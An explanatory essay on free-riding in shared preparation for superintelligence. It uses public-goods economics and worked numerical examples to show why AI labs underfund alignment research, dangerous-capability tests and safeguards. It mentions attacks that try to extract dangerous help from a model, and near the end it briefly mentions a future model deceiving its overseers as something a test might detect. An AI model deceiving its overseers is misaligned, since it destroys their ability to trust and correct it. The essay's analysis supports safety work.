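# Free-riding in shared preparation for superintelligence

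## What shared preparation is, and which parts of it are public goods

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026, but several companies are trying to build one. A good deal of work could make its arrival less dangerous, including research on making AI systems do what their designers intend (alignment research), tests for dangerous abilities, defences against engineered diseases, and plans for people who lose their jobs. Much of this work benefits organisations that paid for none of it. Shared preparation is the work that does so, whether it happens before superintelligence arrives or during the transition.

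People free-ride when they benefit from a good that others provide and contribute less than they would if the good depended on their own share. The philosopher Tim Juvshik uses the example of a city subway in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*. Every resident gains if the subway exists, but each gains slightly more by leaving the taxes and fares to everyone else. If all of them reason that way, the city has no subway. Free-riders may act in good faith and may contribute something. A company with a large safety team is still free-riding if it would hire more people without its competitors' research to rely on.

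### Rival goods and excludable goods

A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the provider can shut out people who do not pay. These two properties give four types of good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with international examples. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable. Ocean fish are a common good, because each catch leaves fewer fish but no one can easily keep other boats away. An academic journal is a club good, because any number of people can read it but the publisher can limit access to subscribers. A stable climate is a public good, because one country can enjoy it without using it up and no country can bar another from it.

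Pure public goods are rare, as Anomaly (2009) pointed out, but impure ones have much the same problem. An AI model, however useful, is closer to a club good, because its developer can charge for access and cut off anyone who doesn't pay. Juvshik calls AI itself a public good because it could benefit everyone, but that stretches the term.

The main kinds of preparation sort as follows.

| Kind of preparation | Does use leave less for others? | Can the provider shut out non-payers? | Nearest type |
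|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment research | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Methods and results: no. Testers' time: yes | Yes, until the tester publishes | Club good that publication turns into a public good |
| Incident reports | No | Only if the report stays within a closed group | Public or club good |
| Repair of widely used software | No | Not for open-source code; a vendor can reserve repairs for customers | Mostly a public good |
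| Biological defence | Vaccine designs and outbreak warnings: no. Vaccine doses: yes | Not from the benefit of fewer outbreaks; yes for doses | Public good with private parts |
| Plans for job loss | The plan and the social peace it buys: no. Payments and training places: yes | A state can limit payments to residents, but not social peace to taxpayers | National public good with private parts |
| Restraint on speed | No | No | Public good |

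Alignment research is in the top row only when it is published. A laboratory can instead keep its findings behind non-disclosure agreements, which makes them a club good with one member. *Position* (2025), which proposes that AI laboratories release small versions of their models, cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that private firms invest less in ideas than would be best for society because ideas are easy to copy. Exploratory research probably suffers most from this underinvestment because, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains, it has large upfront costs and much of its value goes to others.

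The closest precedent for incident reports is disease reporting. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), counts the reporting of outbreaks as a global public good. When China kept the SARS outbreak secret, he writes, other countries lost the chance to protect themselves, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. China broke no reporting rule, because the international regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. An AI developer whose system misbehaves is in a similar position, because reporting the incident exposes the developer to embarrassment and legal risk, while the warning mainly helps others.

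In biological defence, the private part of a good can draw money away from the public part. Barrett expects countries to spend too little on preventing the release of a pathogen, which protects everyone, and more on stockpiling vaccines, which protect whoever holds them.

Restraint on speed differs from other kinds of preparation because nobody has to build anything. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models that proposal with two firms, where the risk of disaster grows as capability pulls ahead of safety. If one firm slows down and the gap narrows, both are safer, but the free rider also gains ground on its rival. Under some conditions, both firms therefore race even though a disaster would end the profits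 of both.

### Supplying a safety technique and adopting it

A published technique costs nothing to read. Using it can cost a great deal, in computing power, in delay or in lost performance, and that cost falls on the user alone. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, follow the AI researcher Paul Christiano in calling it a safety tax: the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent system that is not. In their model a developer's level of safety is

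*s* = *A* · *X*^*α* · *p*^(−*θ*)

where *X* is the computing power it devotes to safety, *p* is the performance of its system, *A* is how productive safety spending is, and *α* is how well safety scales with that spending. The tax sits in *θ*. When *θ* is large, every gain in performance makes the system harder to keep safe. When *θ* is zero or negative there is little or no tax, which may be the situation for self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that was fast and unsafe.

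Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), the safety tax is the reasoning performance a model loses through safety training. This is convenient to measure, but it leaves out delay and running costs, which may matter more to a company in a hurry.

Some measured alignment taxes are small. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one model, about 1 per cent of the training text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. When asked to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, this model chose the misaligned one 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the model trained without those documents. On questions that no documents had been written to match, the rate was 6 per cent compared with 40. Average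 performance on seven capability tests dropped by at most 4 percentage points. The team released the models, data and tests, so any developer can use the method. Whether developers will use it depends on how much a loss of up to 4 points matters to them, and on whether a result from small models answering two-choice questions holds for much larger ones.

The tax can also fall. Anthropic screens conversations with its model Claude using classifiers, small models that look for attempts to extract dangerous help. According to figures collected in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, an early version cut the success rate of synthetic attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent but added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of running the model. The next generation adds roughly 1 per cent. A competitor that would have rejected the early version because of its cost might well accept the newer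 one.

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry summarises Christiano's distinction between paying the tax and reducing it. Research that lowers the tax is a public good once it is published. Paying the tax is a private cost, but the resulting lower risk of catastrophe is also a public good, because nobody can confine that benefit to the payer's customers. An organisation can therefore free-ride by leaving the research to others or by leaving its competitors to run the expensive safeguards.

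Safety also has some private return. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may still spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of its spending. The analysis concerns harms such as toxic output and misinformation, which customers notice and dislike. The incentive is probably weaker for a catastrophe that no customer has experienced.

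### Barrett's five classes

Countries provide some public goods almost without trying and others hardly at all. Barrett traced much of the difference to how individual efforts combine into the shared good, which may be called the supply rule. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), he sorts public goods into five classes.

Some goods depend on the single best effort. If one country has a working system for deflecting asteroids, it protects the whole planet. Similarly, an American charity paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, largely to protect Americans, and the whole world now uses them. The country with the most to gain may pay for such a good by itself, although Anomaly notes that governments would still prefer another capable country to pay.

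The supply of a weakest-link good depends on the least successful contributor. A disease is not eradicated while it survives in any country, so one country's failure is a failure for all. The campaign to eradicate smallpox nearly failed, even though Barrett's chapter puts its extra cost at about $100 million over a decade and the savings at about $1.35 billion a year.

Climate change mitigation depends on total effort, since the atmosphere responds to the sum of emissions regardless of who cuts them. Countries supply mutual restraint goods by refraining from something, such as using nuclear weapons. Coordination goods only require countries to do the same thing, as when pilots and air traffic controllers share a language. Once most countries have settled on a standard, the rest have their own reasons to follow. Enforcement is the main problem for total effort and mutual restraint, but it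 is seldom a problem for coordination or for a single best effort.

### Superintelligence as a public good

Wulfsohn (2016), in *Friendly AI as a global public good*, applied this scheme to friendly AI, by which he meant safe superintelligence that serves humanity as a whole. Assuming that governments would lead its development, he classed solving the technical problems, such as keeping control of the system and giving it the right values, as a single best effort. He expected some country to make a substantial attempt at this, provided there was no race.

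Wulfsohn worried more about what would happen after success. A government that controlled superintelligence might keep the benefits for its own country or allies, and preventing that requires mutual restraint. Fear of this outcome could start a race, which would displace the technical work. His precedent for avoiding this was the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even in wars where a nuclear power might have gained from breaking it.

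The distinction between discovery and use has held up well, but the optimistic half of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2016. Companies lead the field now, and a company captures a much smaller share of the world's gain from solved alignment than a large country would, so it has less reason to pay the whole cost alone. A best effort also settles only the discovery. Adoption looks more like a weakest-link good. In the base case of their model, Jensen and colleagues multiply together each developer's probability of causing no disaster. With three developers at 99 per cent each, the world's chance of escaping is about 97 per cent. If one of them drops to 80 per cent, the figure falls to about 78, and the other two cannot lift it above 80 however much they spend. (In another version only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and then a careless developer matters only in so far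 as it might win.)

Blomquist and colleagues place parts of AI safety in three of Barrett's classes. Breakthroughs in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, depend on a single best effort. Common standards for assessing safety depend on total effort, and basic monitoring wherever anyone develops or deploys AI is a weakest-link good. They also separate the core good, a world in which AI is safe, from the tools that produce it. Nobody can exclude a country from the core good, but the tools include computing power, funding and specialists, which are all rival and excludable. A government may also guard a safety tool because it gives the country a technological edge.

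Their more troublesome qualification is what they call the safety-capability paradox. Better methods for interpreting a model's inner workings help its overseers, but may also help engineers build a more powerful and riskier model. Incident procedures, content monitoring and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to share without spreading capability, but alignment research and reliability improvements are not. A developer that gets a better product out of its safety research has a private reason to pay for it, which eases the shortage caused by free-riding, but also a reason to keep the results secret. However, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) identifies areas of mutual interest in which developers would gain from sharing research and information widely.

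Blomquist and colleagues also worry that the public-good framing helps the leading developers avoid responsibility. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk can shift blame to others. Expecting companies to bear the cost of their advances and then give them away could also discourage them from investing at all. Poorer countries complain that safety requirements written elsewhere may slow their access to the technology. The point about accountability seems right about who is to blame, but it doesn't change the incentive. A developer that accepts full responsibility for its own system still pays the whole cost of a safeguard and receives only part of the benefit.

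### Four reasons for doing little

An organisation may neglect shared preparation because it is free-riding, but also because it fears losing a race, doesn't believe in the danger, or thinks the work is better done later. These motives can look identical from outside, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

A developer that could build a test for whether its models help people make biological weapons might put its engineers on something else because it expects a competitor to publish one. The developer is free-riding if it would build the test when no one else was going to.

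Now suppose the test exists, the model fails it, and the developer releases the model anyway because fixing the problem would take two months and a rival is about to launch. The developer is afraid of losing a race. It would willingly wait if its rival had to wait too, whereas a pure free rider would let the rival do the work and do less itself. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, likewise treat race dynamics separately from failures of collective action, though they note that competition often causes those failures. Developers have known about the danger for years. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Governments face the same pressure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is stronger when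 they believe other countries are not taking comparable measures.

Company leaders who think that advanced AI will be easy to control see no reason to buy much safety, whatever their competitors do. Leaders who believe this see restraint on speed as a delay with little benefit. Jensen and colleagues model something close to this with developers who overestimate *A*, the productivity of safety spending, and so conclude that a little will be enough. Other companies know about a risk but are indifferent to it. Grey and Segerie give the example of Ford, which knew that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode in a rear-end collision, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept selling the car.

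Finally, a government may put off a retraining programme until it can see which occupations AI is displacing, since money spent now could train people for jobs that are about to vanish. This can be sensible, but a technology is easiest to steer while its effects are still unclear, and by the time they are clear it may be too embedded to change easily. Grey and Segerie discuss this problem as the Collingridge dilemma. A free rider can also use uncertainty as an excuse for delay. A government is probably deferring in earnest if it has set aside the money and named the conditions for spending it. If it has done neither, it may be waiting for somebody else to pay.

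## Why organisations contribute too little

Economists have a standard method for calculating how much of a public good people will pay for when each decides separately. A small example shows how it works, with arbitrary numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Three AI laboratories benefit from the same shared preparation, such as published alignment research. Each unit costs 1, and every lab benefits from the total, *G*, whoever paid for it. In the same money, a lab's benefit is

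2*a*√*G*

where *a* stands for how much the lab has at stake. The first lab has *a* = 6, the second 3 and the third 1. Because of the square root, each further unit is worth less than the one before. When the labs already have *G* units, one more is worth about *a*/√*G*.

### Samuelson's condition

A company that rents office space should stop when another room would be worth less to it than the rent. A public good needs a different test, because one unit serves everybody at once. The economist Paul Samuelson gave that test its mathematical form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), developing a theory that he traced to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers. Add up what one more unit is worth to every beneficiary, and keep buying until the sum has fallen to the cost of the unit. For the three labs this means

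6/√*G* + 3/√*G* + 1/√*G* = 1

so √*G* is 10 and the labs together should buy 100 units. They are not the only beneficiaries, though. If the stakes of everyone outside the labs add another 10 to the sum, √*G* is 20 and the best level is 400.

If each lab decides for itself, the first buys until 6/√*G* equals 1, at 36 units. Another unit would then be worth 0.5 to the second lab and about 0.17 to the third, so neither adds anything. No lab can do better by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs the same, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium.

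| Lab | Stake (*a*) | Units it would buy if the others bought none | Net gain when each decides separately | Net gain at 100 units, with costs in proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 36 | 36 | 60 |
| Second | 3 | 9 | 36 | 30 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| All three | 10 | | 84 | 100 |

The last column shows that the labs gain more in total under the efficient outcome, but if they split the bill in proportion to their stakes, the second and third labs are worse off than when they were free-riding. Some other splits would leave all three better off, but the first lab would have to pay at least 68 of the 100 units, although it has only 60 per cent of the stake.

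A coordinator could try to find the right level by asking each lab how much it has at stake and charging it accordingly. Samuelson thought that decentralised pricing would fail here because "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" (quoted in the blog post *Paul Samuelson*, 2017). If the second lab says it has no stake, the coordinator buys 49 units instead of 100 and sends that lab no bill. The lab's net gain is then 42, compared with 30 for telling the truth. The third lab also gains by lying, and once both lie, the first lab is again paying for 36 units by itself. In practice, an AI company can understate its stake fairly safely, since outsiders would find it hard to prove that it privately takes a risk more seriously than it admits.

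### Olson on large and small groups

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interest often keeps people from acting on a common interest, contrary to what many social scientists had assumed. A member who pays for a collective good receives only a fraction of the benefit. That member will still pay for some of it if the fraction is larger than the ratio of the total cost to the group's total benefit. At 36 units, the three labs' benefits add up to 120, so the ratio is 0.3. The first lab's fraction is 0.6, so it pays.

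Olson called a group with at least one such member a privileged group. It will probably get some of the good without any agreement, but usually too little, and the member with the most at stake carries more than its share of the cost. Olson described this as a tendency towards "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. In the example, both labs end with a net gain of 36, even though the first pays the whole bill and the second has half as much at stake.

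The first lab could threaten to stop paying unless the second contributes. Olson doubted such threats would be credible, because the larger member loses more when the supply falls. If the second lab gave in and bought 9 units, the first would still want another 27, and the second lab knows this.

The threat works better if the first lab can commit to it in advance. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* examines what happens when one party moves first and the other sees its choice. If the first lab irrevocably commits to spending nothing, the second buys 9 units for itself. The first lab's net gain is then 36, the same as when it paid for everything, but the total falls from 36 units to 9. If the second lab's stake were slightly larger, the first would be better off making the commitment. Labs with similar stakes therefore have the most to gain from committing to spend nothing. Varian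 advises having the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first, since its partner was going to pay anyway and it has no costs to shift.

Group size matters because it changes each member's fraction of the total stake. If ten equal labs divide the total stake of 10, each has *a* = 1 and together they buy one unit, although the efficient level is still 100. Two equal labs would buy 25. The three unequal labs buy 36 because one of them holds so much of the stake. Olson likewise expected unequal groups to do better than equal ones. A group can also grow by adding members who bring their own stakes. If seven more labs with *a* = 1 join the original three, the group still buys 36 units, but the efficient level rises from 100 to 289.

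Larger groups also cost more to organise, and even a small group may need organising when the good has a high starting cost. Suppose the three labs need a joint testing centre that costs 40 to set up before it can produce anything. The first lab's net gain of 36 would no longer cover the expense, so it would not build the centre alone, although the three together would still gain 60. Olson called a group intermediate when no member will pay for the good alone but there are few enough members for each to notice whether the others are contributing. Such a group may get the good if it coordinates, but theory alone doesn't settle whether it will.

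In a latent group, nobody notices whether any one member contributes. The outsiders in the example are such a group if they number in the millions. Their combined stake equals that of all three labs, but each person's share is far too small to justify paying for anything. Olson argued that latent groups need compulsion or a separate reward that goes only to contributors.

The frontier developers are few enough to form what Olson called a privileged or intermediate group, which is more likely than a large group to provide a shared good. However, Olson also distinguished groups whose members welcome newcomers, such as a lobbying association that splits its costs, from groups whose members would rather see others leave, such as competing firms in a market. AI developers are in both situations, since a prosperous competitor can pay for more safety research but is also a more dangerous rival.

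### Crowding out

Suppose a philanthropist gives the three labs 20 units of preparation. The first lab wants a total of 36, so it now buys only 16 itself, and the total stays at 36. The gift has in effect gone to the first lab, and the second and third labs gain nothing. The total would rise only if the philanthropist gave more than 36 units, and reaching 100 would take a gift of 100.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved that small redistributions of wealth among contributors to a public good leave their total contribution unchanged. Suppose a government takes 5 from one contributor and gives it to another. If the first contributes 5 less and the second 5 more, each has the same money left for private use as before, and the public good is the same size. Both were satisfied with that position before, so neither wants to leave it. In a review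 of this literature, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) stress that the result fails when a transfer turns a contributor into a free rider or involves someone who was already free-riding.

This exception could be useful. Faias and colleagues describe a result by the economists Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which free riders give money to the only contributor and everyone gains. If two free riders each give $1, the contributor receives $2. If it spends enough of that on the public good, each free rider gets back more than it gave. This would not work for the three labs, because their willingness to pay depends only on what they have at stake, not on how rich they are. A real company short of cash might well spend more on safety if it had more money. For the same reason, it might respond to a gift of 20 by cutting its own spending by less than 20.

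Government spending can have as little effect as private gifts. The lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) describe a government that taxes two households, uses part of the money to subsidise their contributions to a public good, and buys more of the good with the rest. The total amount of the good stays the same as long as the households are still contributing. The subsidy fails because every pound spent on it reduces the government's direct purchases. Similarly, a government that moved money from its own safety institute into subsidies for company safety teams could fail to increase the total amount of safety work.

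A subsidy paid for with new money from outside the group works differently, because it lowers the price of the next unit. If the philanthropist offers to pay 40 per cent of the cost of each unit, the first lab faces a price of 0.6 and buys 100 units. The philanthropist spends 40, whereas a simple gift would have cost 100.

These calculations all assume that each lab knows how much the others value the good. The economists Barbieri and Malueg dropped that assumption and found that an outside contribution can displace an equal, smaller or larger amount of private spending. A funder therefore can't assume one-for-one displacement, but still needs some evidence that the recipient would not have done the work anyway.

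### Weakest link and best single effort

The discussion so far has assumed that the labs' efforts add up, which is one of the supply rules in Barrett's classification. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this case with two others, in which supply depends on the smallest or the largest contribution. Varian summarises those results and extends them to computer security.

Under the weakest-link rule, all three labs are only as safe as the one that does least. This might describe protection against the theft of a dangerous model, if all the labs have similar models and a thief needs only one. If each lab has a stake of 3 and the other two are each spending 4, the third has no reason to spend 5, because the extra unit would add nothing to the minimum. It also has no reason to spend less than 4, because that would lower the minimum and lose it more than it saved. Spending 4 each is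 therefore stable, as is every other equal level from 0 to 9. All three labs prefer 9, which is also the efficient level for the group. They will reach it if each trusts the others to match it, and may stay at 0 if nobody does. Varian shows that moving in turn solves this problem, because the first lab can spend 9 knowing that the others will follow.

Trust alone is not enough when the stakes are unequal. With the original stakes of 6, 3 and 1, the third lab will never spend more than 1, and the other two have no reason to spend more than that. The efficient level is about 11 each, but the third lab would lose money at that level. The first would gain about 18, more than enough to compensate the third.

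An outside gift can also do far more good here than when efforts add up. If a philanthropist gives the third lab 9 units of security that it cannot resell, the lab stops buying its own single unit, and the other two have a reason to raise their spending from 1 unit to 9 each. The gift displaces 1 unit of spending, rather than the 9 it would displace under the additive rule, and draws in 16 if the two labs trust each other to match it.

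*Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg) finds that when the parties do not know one another's costs, several equilibria remain and even the best is inefficient. The pure weakest-link rule may be too strict, however. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes, 2007) considers "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. These goods have only one equilibrium, so the parties do not have to guess which of many contribution levels the others expect.

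Under the best-single-effort rule, where Wulfsohn placed the technical problems of superintelligence, only the largest contribution counts. The first lab may pay for 36 units while the others pay nothing, just as it did when efforts added up. Varian treats the two cases as equivalent, with the party that has the highest ratio of benefit to cost always paying. But under this rule a lab cannot top up another lab's work, so it has to accept that lab's programme as it is or pay for a complete one of its own.

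This can leave it unclear which lab will pay. Suppose the second lab's stake is 4 instead of 3. If the second lab has already paid for a programme of 16 units, the first lab gets a benefit of 48 for free. Paying for a better programme would bring the first lab a net gain of only 36, so it uses the second lab's. If the first lab has already paid for 36 units, the second lab uses those. Both outcomes are stable, and each lab prefers the one in which the other pays. The group is much better off when the first lab pays, but uncertainty about who will pay gives each lab a reason to wait for the other.

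Even when it is clear which lab will pay for the research, that lab may not be the one that can do it at the lowest cost. If the third lab could do the research at half the usual cost, the group would want it to do all the work. But the third lab has so little at stake that it would buy only 4 units on its own, so the more expensive first lab would do the research instead. The labs can easily avoid this waste if the first lab can hire the third. Hiring would not fix the larger problem, which is that the first lab would still order too little research because it ignores the benefit to everyone else.

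In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer expected free-riding to be least severe under the weakest-link rule and most severe under best single effort, and their experiments supported this.

### Whether a large developer would pay alone

One objection is that an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars has strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, so it might pay for the necessary research whatever anyone else does. The example partly supports this, since the first lab does pay, and 36 units are much better than none.

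But 36 units are only 36 per cent of what the three labs would choose together, and 9 per cent of the best level when the benefit to outsiders is included. With this benefit curve, the fraction of the efficient level that one party supplies is the square of its share of the total benefit. The first lab receives 30 per cent of the world's benefit, so it supplies 0.3 squared, or 9 per cent, of the efficient level. A developer would need about 71 per cent of the world's benefit to supply half of the efficient level alone. No company is likely to receive close to that share when a catastrophe threatens everybody.

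The free-rider problem is worse when the benefits of preparation tail off slowly, so that large additional efforts would still be very useful. If the benefits grow with the logarithm of total preparation, *G*, a party with 30 per cent of the benefit supplies 30 per cent of the efficient level. If they grow with *G* to the power of three quarters, which flattens more slowly, the same party supplies less than 1 per cent. Nobody knows which curve fits preparation for superintelligence.

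A large developer's self-interest is most likely to provide enough funding when a project comes in one size. Suppose a set of tests costs 30, is worth 50 to the largest developer and 40 to everyone else combined, and would be no better if anyone spent more on it. The developer pays for the tests, and no further spending is needed. If the tests cost 60, no one pays, although they are worth 90 in total. So a large developer's self-interest may be enough to fund a cheap, clearly defined safeguard, but it is a poor reason to expect a long research programme to get the right amount of funding.

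Governments have larger stakes because they can count their citizens' interests. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could act as a privileged group for AI safety, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves but also protect others. In the example, a government that cared about all three labs and half of the outsiders would choose 225 of the ideal 400 units, a large improvement on 36. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting without coordination could also intensify a race and undo some of the benefit.

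### Private returns

The pure theory predicts less giving than actually occurs in at least one familiar case, charity. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if charity were a pure public good, the fraction of people who gave would shrink towards zero as the population grew. Because very many people do give, Andreoni concluded that they must have other motives as well. Economists often model one of these as a "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given something oneself.

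A company can also get a commercial return from its own contribution. Safety work may make its products more reliable, attract customers or help it recruit researchers. Suppose these effects earn the first lab an extra 4√*g*, where *g* is the number of units it pays for itself. It now buys 64 units instead of 36. The efficient level for the three labs also rises, from 100 to 144, because the extra sales are a real gain. The first lab therefore supplies 44 per cent of the efficient level, up from 36 per cent. Crowding out is also weaker. If someone else gives 20 units, the lab now cuts its own purchases by about 14, because units that others pay for bring it no additional customers.

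The return raises the total only if it applies to the last unit a lab buys. Suppose customers reward only basic reliability, so that each lab's first 5 units pay for themselves and later ones bring in no sales. The second and third labs buy 5 units each. The first lab then cuts its spending by 10, and the total is still 36. All three labs could truthfully advertise their contributions to safety, although the world would be no safer than when one lab paid for everything.

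Private returns also influence what kind of work companies do. A company guided by customer demand will tend to fund research that reduces a chatbot's false answers and leave someone else to develop a test for whether a future model would deceive its overseers, even if the test is worth more to the world.

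## Why organisations wait for others

An organisation willing to pay for shared preparation may still delay. It may expect another organisation to do the work, or to find out first whether the work is useful. It may think that better AI will soon do the same job for less, or count on a government to cover its losses if things go badly. Some of these reasons would make sense even if it had nobody to free-ride on.

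### Another may pay

Some jobs need only one volunteer, such as writing and publishing a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) studied a simple game of this kind. Each of *n* players decides, without seeing what the others do, whether to volunteer. If at least one does, everyone receives a benefit *b*, and each volunteer loses a smaller amount *c*. If nobody volunteers, nobody receives anything.

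As under the best-single-effort rule, an outcome where one lab contributes and the rest don't is stable, but identical labs that can't talk to each other can't choose which lab that will be. The other possibility is that every lab contributes with the same probability, *p*.

A lab that pays gets *b* − *c* for certain. A lab that holds back gets *b* unless all *n* − 1 others hold back too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). Labs will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same:

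*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)]

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

and the chance that nobody pays is (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows what happens if the work costs a fifth of what it is worth to each lab.

| Labs | Chance that a given lab pays | Nobody pays | Exactly one pays | Two or more pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 33% | 58% |
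| 6 | 28% | 14% | 33% | 52% |
| Very many | Near 0 | 20% | 32% | 48% |

One contribution serves a group of any size, which should favour bigger groups, but each member of a bigger group also has more people to leave the job to. *Let George Do It*, a paper on Diekmann's game, connects this tension with Olson's pessimism about large groups. The third column is based on the condition that a lab is indifferent between contributing and holding back only if there is a 20 per cent chance that all the others hold back, whatever the size of the group. The group fails if the others all hold back and the lab does too. The chance of the lab holding back rises from 20 per cent with two labs to 72 per cent with six.

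Diekmann noted that payoffs in this equilibrium are very low. Each lab expects to gain *b* − *c*, the same as if it paid every time, because the risk that nobody pays cancels the benefit of sometimes avoiding the cost. If six labs drew lots to decide who pays, each would bear a sixth of the cost on average, and they would always get the test. Ginzburg (2025) notes in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* that experiments tend to support the prediction that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, but not the prediction that larger groups fail more often.

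The equilibrium is also strange when labs are unequal. Suppose the work costs one lab 20 per cent of its benefit and another lab 50 per cent. Each lab must do the work with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between doing it and waiting, so the lab with more to gain does the work half the time and the lab with less to gain does it 80 per cent of the time. Few people would expect real companies to act like that, so the formula is more useful for labs of similar size than for a group with one obvious leader.

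Waiting is more dangerous when a job needs more than one volunteer. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) analyses games in which players get a shared benefit only if some minimum number of them pay. If two labs out of six have to pay, a lone volunteer loses its money and achieves nothing, so the situation in which nobody volunteers is stable. A reward pool shared among volunteers can break this trap if it is larger than one volunteer's cost, because a lone volunteer would collect the whole pool and gain more than it paid.

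#### Waiting month by month

If nobody has published the test this month, a lab can still publish it next month. Economists call this kind of game a war of attrition, because each player loses by waiting but hopes that another will give in first.

Suppose the finished work is worth 1 a month to each lab from the day it exists, doing it costs 10, and the labs discount the future at 1 per cent a month. A permanent benefit of 1 a month is then worth 100 today, so a lab that pays at once gains 90. If it waits a month and then pays, it gets the same 90 a month later, which costs it 1 per cent of 90, or 0.9. If another lab pays during that month, it saves 10. Waiting and paying are equally attractive when the chance of being saved by somebody else is 0.9/10, or 9 per cent a month. In symbols, with a monthly benefit *v* and a discount rate *r*, the other labs must give in at a combined rate of

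*v*/*c* − *r*

With two labs, each gives in and does the work at a rate of 9 per cent a month. Their combined rate is 18 per cent, so the expected delay is 1/0.18, or about 5.6 months. With six labs, each lab's five rivals together give in at 9 per cent a month, so each lab gives in at 1.8 per cent and all six at 10.8 per cent. The expected delay is then about 9.3 months, and the chance that nobody has done the work after a year is 27 per cent.

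All of this delay is waste. If one of the six labs paid the 10 on the first day, the group would gain 590. In the war of attrition, each lab expects to gain 90, for a group total of 540, so the group's expected loss from waiting is 50.

*Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) analyses a version in which each player knows its own cost but not the others'. Players with higher costs wait longer, so the player with the lowest cost volunteers, but only after a delay. For example, suppose each lab's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, and ignore discounting. With two labs, a lab whose cost is 8 volunteers after about 2.4 months if the other has not, and one whose cost is 12 after about 11. The expected delay is 4.2 months with two labs and 5.4 with six, compared with 5 and 8.3 if every lab is known to have a cost of 10. Adding labs still lengthens the delay,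 but by much less than when all costs are known to be equal, because a larger group is more likely to include a lab with a low cost.

A long wait isn't inevitable either when everyone knows how burdensome volunteering would be for each player. Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, show that for every player there is an equilibrium in which that player volunteers at once and the others never do. If all the labs expect the same one to volunteer, that lab can do no better than to volunteer. The group benefits, but a reputation for stepping in puts the lab at a disadvantage, so it would rather not have one.

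A lab might even avoid finding out how cheaply it could do a job. In Morath (2011), *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, two players can each find out for free what the job would cost them, and each sees whether the other has looked. If nobody volunteers before a time limit, a lottery picks one of them. When the time limit is short, a player who hasn't looked goes by the average cost and prefers to risk the lottery. If the other player has looked and found that its cost is low, it then does best to volunteer immediately. So each player would prefer that only the other knew its own cost. When the time limit is long, ignorance no longer gives an advantage and both players want the information.

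In *Preemption contests between groups*, Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019) found that more competition between groups reduces delay when the first to take a burdensome action wins a prize for their whole group. Two alliances of AI companies that each wanted to write the industry's testing standard might move faster than a single alliance. Rivalry helps only with work that offers such a prize, and it could also produce a hasty standard.

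### Another may learn first

A lab may also wait because it doesn't know whether the work is worth doing. Suppose a new safeguard costs 10 to install and is equally likely to be worth 25 or nothing to the lab. Installing it now has an expected gain of 2.5. If another lab installs it first and publishes the results, the waiting lab can install it only if it works. It then has an even chance of gaining 15 and otherwise spends nothing, so its expected gain is 7.5, minus any loss from the delay. If no other lab will go first, though, the lab is better off taking the gamble than going without the safeguard.

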